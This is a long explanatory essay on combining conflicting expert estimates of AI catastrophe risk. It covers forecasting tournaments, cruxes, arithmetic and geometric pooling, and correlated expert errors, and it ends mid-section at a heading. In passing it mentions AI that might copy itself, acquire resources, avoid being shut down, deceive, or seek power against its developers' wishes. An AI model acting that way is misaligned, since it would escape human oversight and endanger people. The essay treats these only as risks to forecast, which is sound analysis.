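There is better evidence that the time experts spend on a question changes their answers. In the 2023 project, participants considered what they would believe if, by 2030, AI had caused two disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. After about ten minutes on this question, the median concerned participant said the probability of an existential catastrophe would be 37%. When they later spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disaster. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Even after the hour, individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

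### Revising answers over several rounds

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. It should reduce disagreement caused by misread definitions or hasty reasoning, and leave disagreement that persists after experts have considered the other side's reasons. The Saeri et al. study of 272 experts was a Delphi study with three rounds in late 2025.

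On current trajectories, the mean estimated probability that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5%. It was 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

Experts could interpret the study's broad definition of catastrophe differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm that the experts considered, including financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Two experts could both answer 20% while one imagined an expensive cyberattack and the other a dictatorship. Saeri et al. acknowledge this and say permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million in their definition. They also described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

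Repeated rounds can't fix a question that people keep interpreting differently. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, and experts disagreed about whether they were judging harm to the systems or to humans. Saeri et al. left those ratings out of their main charts.

The experts agreed substantially about how vulnerable each group, such as users or developers, was to each risk. Saeri et al. counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They found consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". But it is easier to agree about who would suffer than about how likely a disaster is. When each expert chose the three risks that worried them most, no risk was on more than 27% of the lists, compared with the 12.5% expected from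 random choices.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the 2022 tournament suspected that the sceptics had simply not heard the best arguments, and the 2023 project partly tested this. The institute used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so a ratio of 170 is not the typical gap between two experts.

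Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with a member of the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle the dispute. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this century decisive, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

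The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of the second change was due to events outside the project. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates still did not overlap.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched the other side's own. Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group, although a few complained that their opponents had misunderstood them or got facts wrong. Understanding a view well enough to be moved by it may take longer than eight weeks.

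*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, is a peer-reviewed account of an adversarial collaboration whose participants did not converge. That result is not unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. Most of the projects produced no clear winner, and the most common result was a better understanding of the problem. All 29 scholars had completed their projects, so the survey may make the method look better than it is.

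### What would change each side's mind

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's estimate. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030, and tested the most promising. For each one, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to existential catastrophe if the event happened. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a related project from May 2022 to October 2023 that used AI experts' forecasts to look for such informative questions.

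The best question for narrowing the gap between the sceptical and concerned groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%.

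If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Their combined forecasts give the finding a 22% chance. Weighted by these chances, the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points, about 5% smaller than before. Most of this reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the abilities.

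The 5% figure is for a typical pair and a single question. The same crux would close about 23% of the gap between two other participants, and would push some pairs further apart. Nobody forecast the combined effect of several cruxes, which might be considerably larger. These figures are also predictions about changes of mind, which people predict badly. For example, concerned participants did not expect new policies to affect their estimates much, yet some cited new policies when they lowered their estimates during the project.

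There is also a mathematical reason to expect people with very low estimates not to change them much. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Expert B on the five-person panel, at 0.1%, can therefore see at most a 5% chance of later reaching the 2% threshold, because 5% of 2% is already 0.1%. The limit is 0.5% for A and 50% for C, who is at 1%. D, at 10%, could consistently see up to a 92% chance that new evidence will lower their estimate to 2%. These are upper limits, not forecasts, but they suggest that a government looking for evidence that might change the panel's advice should first look for evidence that could move C and D.

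Few of the events in the 2023 project would have changed anyone's advice if the threshold for a halt were 2%. The most alarming event, the pair of growing disasters, would have raised the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that convinced most people who had studied it would have reassured the concerned group most, lowering their median estimate to 2%, but they thought it only 5% likely by 2030. If the threshold were 0.5%, the METR finding would be enough to make the median sceptic favour a halt, since it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. These risk estimates are for existential catastrophe, and would be higher for the death of a tenth of humanity.

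Some evidence would drive the groups apart. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would not react. The 22 participants also disagreed about what global economic growth above 15% in a single year would imply. Ten thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

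### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to assume that humanity survives unless a long series of things goes wrong, while the concerned group tended to assume that it dies out unless a long series of things goes right. These assumptions can lead to very different estimates even when no individual probability looks extreme. Suppose, for example, that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before it. The probability of extinction is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians.

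Estimates differ partly because people disagree about what is normal. Sceptics pointed out that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents, they wiped out large mammals there. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

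They also differed in how far they trusted theory. The concerned group commonly argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a capable AI might seek power whatever its developers wanted. Many sceptics accepted that this could happen but wanted to see it in a real system before giving it much weight. They thought arguments with many untested steps had a poor record. The concerned group replied that past trends are a poor guide to a technology unlike any before it.

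Many clever predictions about technology have been wrong, so the sceptics have reason to wait for real examples. Waiting works well when the first example is survivable, but badly if the first clear example is the catastrophe. Forecasting records can't show which approach is better over 75 years, because most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within about two years. Some of the gap may also arise because the sceptics report how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, while the concerned group reports how far the evidence fails to rule one out.

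### What to ask the experts

A government that receives estimates of 1% and 10% should first ask both experts the same question, such as how likely an AI catastrophe is before 2100 if no government orders a halt. Each expert should state how fast they expect AI to progress, and answer both as a percentage and as a chance of 1 in X. If an expert's two answers differ widely, the government shouldn't rely much on either. It should ask separately how much of the risk a halt would remove.

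The experts may also be disagreeing about something other than probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A moral disagreement, such as one about how much future generations matter, should affect the estimate of the loss from a catastrophe, not the estimate of its probability.

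The government can then ask C what would raise their estimate above 2%, and D what would lower theirs below 2%. It should write down the answers before the evidence arrives. Otherwise, an expert who expects AI to be harmless may dismiss a worrying test result as a technicality, while one who expects disaster may treat it as confirmation.

Some disagreement will remain, and waiting for it to disappear amounts to deciding to let development continue. But people who disagree about the risk can still agree on policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. Both would presumably consider a halt if its drawbacks were small enough, even without accepting the concerned group's estimates.

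## Averaging the estimates

Once the five experts have answered the same question, a government can combine their answers into one probability and compare it with the threshold. Statisticians call this pooling. The simplest method, arithmetic pooling, takes the ordinary mean of the n estimates:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

For the panel this is (0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%)/5, or 12.2%. The median, which is the middle estimate when they are in order, is C's 1%. Geometric pooling uses odds instead. You multiply the experts' odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

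o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o/(1 + o).

The panel's odds multiply to about 0.00000000011. The fifth root of that is 0.0102, so the geometric pool is 1.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some authors call this method averaging log-odds.

If the threshold is 2%, the government would halt if it used the mean and continue if it used the median or the geometric pool. The choice of formula matters much less on most questions. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a meteorologist whose three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The mean is 35%, the geometric pool is 31% and the median is 25%, and a governor would probably make the same decision with any of them. The gap is large for the AI panel because its estimates span almost four orders of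 magnitude.

### Which experts affect the result

Small changes to the panel show how differently the three averages behave.

| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| A's estimate falls to one in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A leaves | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| E leaves | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.3% |
| E's estimate rises to 99% | 22.0% | 1% | 2.5% |
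| C's estimate rises to 3% | 12.6% | 3% | 1.3% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates. E contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points, and A, B and C together contribute about 0.2. In a panel of five, a single estimate of 10% brings the mean to 2% even if the other four estimates are zero.

The geometric pool is very sensitive to the lowest estimates. Every time A's estimate falls by a factor of ten, the pool falls by a factor of about 1.6, however low the estimate already is. If A answers zero, the pool is zero, even if the other four experts are 99% sure of a catastrophe. The difference between one in ten thousand and one in a billion may mean little, yet the pool is ten times smaller if A gives the second estimate instead of the first. If A's estimate is left out, the pool rises to 3.2% and the government orders a halt.

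High estimates have less effect on the geometric pool until they get close to certainty. E's estimate would have to rise from 50% to about 97% to bring the pool up to 2%. At 50%, E's log-odds are zero, so geometric pooling treats the estimate as though E had no evidence either way. This is useful in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which combines five runs of an AI forecaster, because a failed run returns 50% by default. If the other four runs say 95%, the failure lowers the mean by about 9 percentage points but the log-odds average by only about 4. But when an AI safety researcher says 50% after years of study, that number is a considered estimate, not a default.

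The size of extreme estimates doesn't affect the median, so nobody can move it by exaggerating an opinion they already hold. With the median, the panel's advice depends on C alone.

A common compromise is to replace the most extreme estimates with the next most extreme before averaging. If we replace A's estimate with B's and E's with D's, the mean falls to 4.2% and the geometric pool stays at 1.0%. The two methods still lead to opposite decisions, so E's very high estimate isn't the only reason for the conflict.

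### Do extreme estimates contain more information?

The case for geometric pooling is strongest when the expert with the extreme estimate knows something the others don't. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, while an insider who has seen secret documents gives it one chance in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider says one in 10,000 instead, the mean is still about 5%, although the insider's evidence is apparently much stronger. The geometric pool falls from about 1.0% to 0.3%.

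A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that defends the arithmetic mean, tested a similar idea with a simulation. The experts all watch the same situation develop, but each stops at a random time. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as the outcome gets closer, so the extreme ones usually come from experts who watched for longer. In this simulation, averaging log-odds was more accurate than averaging probabilities.

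But an extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Anybody would give the first estimate for an ordinary coin, but the second expert seems to know something.

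We can't tell from the estimates alone whether to listen to an outlier. Another reader of the essay imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which makes a ticket look like a very good investment. Somebody replied with a case in which ten people estimate your chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out that a random virus is very unlikely to contain the sequence, and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery case, but here we should listen to the tenth person.

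A's 0.01% could come from a detailed argument that AI cannot kill a tenth of humanity, or it could be the number A gives for any disaster that has never happened. The government should find out which before choosing a formula that gives such an estimate so much influence.

### Splitting the risk into parts

Arithmetic pooling gives the same total whether experts estimate a risk as a whole or in parts, but geometric pooling does not. Suppose two experts both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One thinks there is a 9% chance that people will cause it by misusing AI and a 1% chance that AI will escape human control. The other reverses these figures. If the government asks only about the total, both methods give 10%. If it pools each cause separately and adds the results, arithmetic pooling still gives 10% (5% for each cause), but geometric pooling gives 6.1% (about 3.1% for each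 cause).

It would be strange to become less worried because of how a questionnaire was laid out. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example, in which exactly one of three events must happen but the geometric pool gives each a 32.5% chance, for a total of only 97.5%. One reader replied that the government could scale the probabilities up until they add to 100%. Pettigrew and Weisberg include this scaling in their definition of the method in *Geometric Pooling*, which is why they require a list of outcomes to be fixed in advance. The answer still depends on that list. In the misuse example, the total probability of catastrophe is 6.25% when the list has three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and 10% when it has two.

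### Updating on new evidence

An advantage of geometric pooling is that new evidence can be applied before or after pooling with the same result, if the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose an AI system does something alarming in a safety test, and all five experts agree that this was three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each expert should then multiply their odds by three. The government gets 3.0% if it pools these revised estimates geometrically, and also if it pools the original estimates and then multiplies the pooled odds by three. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, because from the outside the group behaves like one person who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

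If the weights stay equal, the arithmetic mean depends on whether the estimates are pooled before or after updating. Pooling first gives 29.5%, while updating first gives 20.7%.

Defenders of the mean can reply that the weights should not stay equal. E thought the alarming test result was more likely than A did, so the result is a reason to trust E more. If the government adjusts each expert's weight in proportion to how likely they thought the result was, E's weight rises from 20% to 32% and the weighted mean of the revised estimates is 29.5%, the same as when it pooled first. On this view, the inconsistency arises because the government revised the estimates but not the weights. This seems a good reply, although in practice a government may find it hard to work out how likely each expert thought the result was.

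Pettigrew and Weisberg study what happens when two people learn each other's opinions but not each other's evidence. If both started with the same opinions and each saw part of a sequence of coin tosses, geometrically pooling the probabilities they give every possible sequence has the same result as combining all their evidence. They don't think this is a strong argument for geometric pooling, because at least one other formula does the same. Also, a person who has shared all those probabilities has usually revealed the evidence already, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence.

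In a more realistic version, the two people tell each other only how likely they think each possible bias of the coin is. If one saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other saw 30 heads in a different 100, geometric pooling gives the opinion of someone who saw 50 heads in 100. The proportion of heads is right, but the two people saw 200 tosses in total, so the pooled opinion is less confident than it should be.

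Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that in many such cases, pooling opinions about the bias geometrically has the same effect as pooling predictions of the next toss arithmetically. This matters here because the AI panel's estimates are predictions of one event. Suppose two engineers each test 100 components, and the first sees ten failures while the second sees none. If both began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the first should give the next component a 10.8% chance of failing and the second should give it 1.0%. Somebody who had seen all 200 tests would say 5.4%. The mean of the engineers' predictions, 5.9%, is closer to that than the geometric pool, 3.3%. So geometric pooling isn't always the better way to combine evidence, even when everybody reasons well. The example doesn't settle which formula suits the panel, because no AI expert has comparable data on civilisations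 that built advanced AI.

### Two ways to score a forecast

Each kind of average also corresponds to a way of measuring accuracy. The Brier score, or quadratic score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so someone who called an event impossible gets an infinitely bad score if it happens.

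Neyman and Roughgarden prove that arithmetic pooling is best under the Brier score and geometric pooling is best under the logarithmic score. The best method here is the one that guarantees the largest improvement in expected score over picking an expert at random and repeating their estimate. Suppose an official hears only from D (10%) and E (50%). Under the Brier score, the official should use the arithmetic mean, 30%, which improves the expected score by 0.04 whether or not there is a catastrophe. Under the logarithmic score, the official should use the geometric pool, 25%, which improves the expected score by about 0.11 in either case.

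Matching a pool to a score helps explain what the choice of formula implies, but it doesn't mean the matching pool will be more accurate in practice. Neyman and Roughgarden point out that someone who uses the logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, while someone who uses the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. The difference between 0.1% and 0.01% doesn't affect a decision with a 2% threshold, which is some reason to prefer the arithmetic mean.

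### How the averages have performed

Geometric pooling usually does better than arithmetic pooling on questions whose outcomes are now known. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that arithmetic pooling is far more common in practice but that geometric pooling often outperforms it, citing work by Satopää and colleagues. Their 2014 study used forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions.

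A later comparison used 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.130 for the geometric pool, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. When recent forecasts got more weight, the scores fell to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122. This weighting improved the mean's score about twice as much as switching from the mean to the geometric pool did. On a later set of 330 questions, the gap was smaller, with the geometric pool scoring 0.090 and the mean 0.094.

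Jaime Sevilla, who has reviewed this evidence, recommends geometric pooling as the default. In the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), he argued that it gives the best results for complex events on both the Brier and the logarithmic score, and that treating AI risk differently would be odd without better evidence or a clear theoretical reason.

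The Metaculus comparison included no estimates below 1% or above 99%, so A and B could not have given their answers. Geometric pooling is most controversial when some estimates are far below 1%, and these data don't show how well it works in those cases. In an older experiment on trivia questions, where individual estimates ran from 5% to 95%, the two methods did about equally well.

The questions also concerned events that happen fairly often. A fair test for the AI panel would need many questions on which experts disagreed by a factor of thousands. If the geometric pool gave 1% and the mean gave 12% on each of a hundred such questions, the two would be easy to tell apart. About one of the events would happen if the geometric pool was right, and about twelve if the mean was right. For an AI catastrophe, we get at most one observation, and it would come too late to use.

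Geometric pools may also score well partly because they are more extreme. When all the estimates are below 50%, the geometric pool is never higher than the mean. If the forecasters on a site are generally underconfident, so that, for example, events they call 20% likely happen only 10% of the time, a formula that gives lower answers will do better for that reason alone. It could do worse on a panel whose members were overconfident.

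### Pushing the pool away from 50%

Some forecasters correct for caution directly by extremizing, which means raising the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1 to move the probability further from 50%. They assume that each person has only part of the evidence and so stays closer to 50% than they would with all of it. Satopää and colleagues got their best results by extremizing the geometric pool.

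A group can know more than any average of its members' estimates reflects. In one card game, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Two of them look at their own cards, and both say that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. But any average of the two estimates is 50%, and extremizing leaves 50% unchanged.

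The right value of γ depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that with two experts, the geometric pool (γ = 1) is exactly right if both are repeating the same evidence. If their evidence is completely separate and they started from 50%, γ should be 2. In the Metaculus data, a γ of 1.5 improved the scores, but 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse. The site's forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a γ that fits old questions may be too high for new ones.

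Extremizing the panel's geometric pool with a factor of 1.5 lowers it from 1.0% to 0.1%. This would be a mistake if the experts didn't start from 50%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both end up at 25% after seeing separate evidence. If they started at 50%, the evidence made the event less likely, and the combined estimate should be 10%. If they started at 10%, the evidence made it more likely, and the combined estimate should be 50%.

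Extremizing with γ = 2 gives 10% in both cases. Most people would start with a low probability of catastrophe, since disasters on that scale are very rare. If D and E started at 0.1% and separate evidence raised their estimates to 10% and 50%, combining that evidence should raise the estimate further. A government shouldn't extremize the panel's pooled estimate towards zero unless it knows where the experts started.

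### What a decision needs

Even if geometric pooling gives better scores, a government deciding whether to halt AI wants a good outcome, and the pooling method can change which option looks better. Suppose the choice is between a certain payoff of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. One expert puts p at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Using the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, the gamble is worth about 25, so it is better than the certain payoff. Using the geometric pool, about 1%, the gamble is worth about 5, so the certain payoff is better.

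If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the mean is 5% and the gamble is still worth 25. The geometric pool is now so low that using it would mean refusing even a prize of 500,000. That seems wrong if you trust both experts equally, because there is then a fair chance that the first is right, and a 10% chance of winning 500,000 is worth far more than 10.

The same reasoning applies to the halt. Suppose that one of the five experts is right about the probability and the government has no idea which, so it gives each of them a one-in-five chance. The expected loss from continuing is

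(1/5) × p₁ × L + (1/5) × p₂ × L + … + (1/5) × p₅ × L,

which is the arithmetic mean times L, or 12.2% of L. If the halt costs 1% of L and removes half the risk, as in the calculation behind the 2% threshold, it reduces the expected loss by 5.1% of L. Using the geometric pool would mean giving up this benefit because A's estimate is very small.

This argument needs two assumptions. One is that the quantity being averaged is the one that matters. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and the government cares about the next 30 years. The risk over 30 years is 96% by the first estimate and 3% by the second, so the mean is 49%. If the government instead averages the yearly risks, it gets 5.05% a year, which compounds to 79% over 30 years. It should work out what each expert's estimate implies for the decision and then average the results.

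The other assumption is that the experts offer competing theories, one of which is roughly right. This is most reasonable when they disagree about basic assumptions, and less so when each has a different piece of the evidence and has already taken the others' opinions into account. Sevilla, too, recommends the arithmetic mean for models that make mutually exclusive assumptions. The disagreement over AI seems closer to that situation than most forecasting questions are, since the two sides start from opposite assumptions about whether humanity survives by default, and the truth may not be somewhere in between.

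A government that isn't sure which average to use can weight each one by its confidence that it is right. If it is 90% confident in the geometric pool, 1.0%, and gives the mean, 12.2%, only a 10% chance of being right, its overall estimate is about 2.1%, just above the threshold. Defenders of geometric pooling could object that this calculation uses an arithmetic mean. But someone who accepts expected value and is unsure which of two probabilities is right has little alternative to weighting them this way.

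If we knew that events with a geometric pool of 1% happened one time in a hundred, even when experts disagreed by a factor of thousands, the government should use 1% and ignore the mean. Good scores on ordinary questions don't show that the pool is this accurate when experts disagree so widely, partly because the Brier score counts errors in either direction equally. Under the losses assumed for the 2% threshold, wrongly continuing is 49 times as bad as wrongly halting.

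The arithmetic mean has its own weakness, because the result depends on giving E a 20% chance of being right. Even if the government cut that chance to 4%, E's estimate would keep the mean at or above 2%. But a government that thinks E is almost certainly wrong shouldn't use equal weights. It also shouldn't let anyone join the panel just by announcing a high number.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

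The choice of average changed the headline figure in a well-known estimate of AI risk. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean of the same results was 9.7%. With a 2% threshold, the panel would halt AI if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used Bates's figure.

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, based on a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. For example, respondents estimated how likely it was that safe AI would be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and that a misbehaving AI would permanently disempower nearly everyone. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gave 18.7%. Respondents' direct estimates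 of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Low answers had a large effect, because a single 10% cuts the product by a factor of ten and no later step can raise it again. The risk was below 3% in about half the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The 1.6% is the geometric pool of all 5,000 results.

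Bates's essay won a third prize of $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, although Schukraft noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the comments on the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, objected that a single answer of 0% would bring the estimate down to zero. Bates had avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, but as a result somebody who said 0.1% had more influence than somebody who said 0%.

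Sanders also questioned the comparison with alien civilisations. The average number of civilisations can be large even if there are probably none. If a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion or zero, the average would be five billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to see nobody. By contrast, if a coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the risk is 18%, and you should act on 18% until you learn how the coin landed. After rereading the essay, Sanders accepted that Bates was combining survey respondents' views, not splitting up probabilities arbitrarily, and came to think that the choice of average was not the greatest problem.

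But if the simulations do represent the chances of living in different worlds, 1.6% is too low. A 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the average.

Bates thought either average was defensible, but that people arguing about them were missing that the risk is probably either low or very high and that we should prepare differently for each. He compared this to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. It would be worth finding out who did the wiring. This is a good argument for research, but an owner who has to decide about insurance before finding out should still use 10%.

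Sevilla defended the geometric pool in the same discussion. He said that anyone who gives a 0% chance is not taking the question seriously and can be ignored. He also argued that the arithmetic mean gives too much power to people with high estimates, since one person in a group of ten can hold the mean to at least a tenth of their own estimate, whatever the others say.

Sevilla thought the real mistake was to treat the six steps as independent. Somebody who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, and mixing answers from different people hides this. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, and the mean is 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes some low answers. Sevilla would have worked out each respondent's overall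 estimate first and then pooled those geometrically.

Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. The geometric pool rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.7% to 17.3%. The choice of average still made a much larger difference than the mixing did, but both averages would now exceed a 2% threshold for a halt.

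## Correcting for shared evidence and faulty arguments

An average treats the experts' estimates as possible answers. A government can also treat them as evidence, as a doctor treats test results, and ask how likely each expert was to give that estimate if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, gave the first theory of expert advice that fully follows Bayes' rule. A government should revise its odds after an expert's report just as it would after a safety test:

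new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if a catastrophe is coming)/(probability of the report if it isn't).

Suppose the government starts with a 1% estimate of catastrophe and D says 10%. If D had a 50% chance of saying this if a catastrophe were coming and a 10% chance otherwise, the odds rise fivefold and the government should move to 4.8%. If D says 10% about every new technology, D would have said it whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the government should stay at 1%. The same 10% from A, who rarely worries about anything, could be much stronger evidence.

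But nobody knows these probabilities for AI. D has never assessed a technology that went on to kill a tenth of humanity, so the government would have to guess what D would say about one.

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

A simpler version assumes that each expert's estimate would be reasonable on its own and corrects only for overlap in their evidence. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives an example in which the starting probability is 50% and two experts say 70% and 80%. If their errors are almost perfectly correlated, the combined estimate is 76%, close to the average. If their errors are unrelated, it is 88%, higher than either estimate.

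The effect is larger for rare events. Suppose three experts all started at 1% and now all say 10%, so each has seen evidence that multiplied their odds by 11. If they all read the same report, the government should use 10%. If they found three unrelated pieces of evidence, it should multiply the original odds by 11 three times, which gives 93%.

This calculation counts the shared starting point only once, which Kahn notes people often fail to do. A government that instead multiplied the three experts' odds together would get 0.14%, wrongly treating their worry as a reason for less concern.

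Applied to the five-expert panel, Kahn's formula gives very different answers depending on where the experts started and how far their errors overlap.

| Where all five experts started | Errors unrelated | Correlation of 0.6 | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.00007% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

If the experts' errors are identical, the combined estimate is the geometric pool, wherever the experts started. But the starting point matters when their errors are unrelated, and the same five estimates can then mean that a catastrophe is nearly certain or almost impossible. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise found the combined result quite sensitive to dependence. Even with a correlation of 0.6, the panel's combined estimate is above the 2% threshold in one row and below it in the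 other two.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

A group of experts with correlated errors provides only as much information as a smaller group of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. If the variance of one expert's error is s², the variance of the group's average error is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts it is s²/m. The two are equal when

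m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r between experts' errors is 0.6, five experts are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.7. The equivalent number of independent experts never exceeds 1/r, however many experts the government adds, so two experts with unrelated errors are worth more than any number with this correlation. Even if r is only 0.1, the 2,778 researchers in the AI Impacts survey are worth about ten independent experts.

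Experts' forecasts often have correlations of 0.6 or more. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate the problem. They compare whole forecasts, and two good forecasters agree partly because both are right. The formula requires the correlation between their errors, which nobody can measure for AI catastrophes.

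Counting the experts on each side can therefore mislead a government in either direction. Suppose 90 experts want AI development to continue and 10 want it halted. If the 90 all rely on one argument and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, together they provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent experts. The 10 provide about as much as 5.3 independent experts if they reached their view by different routes and their errors have a correlation of 0.1.

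### Experts who have read the same arguments

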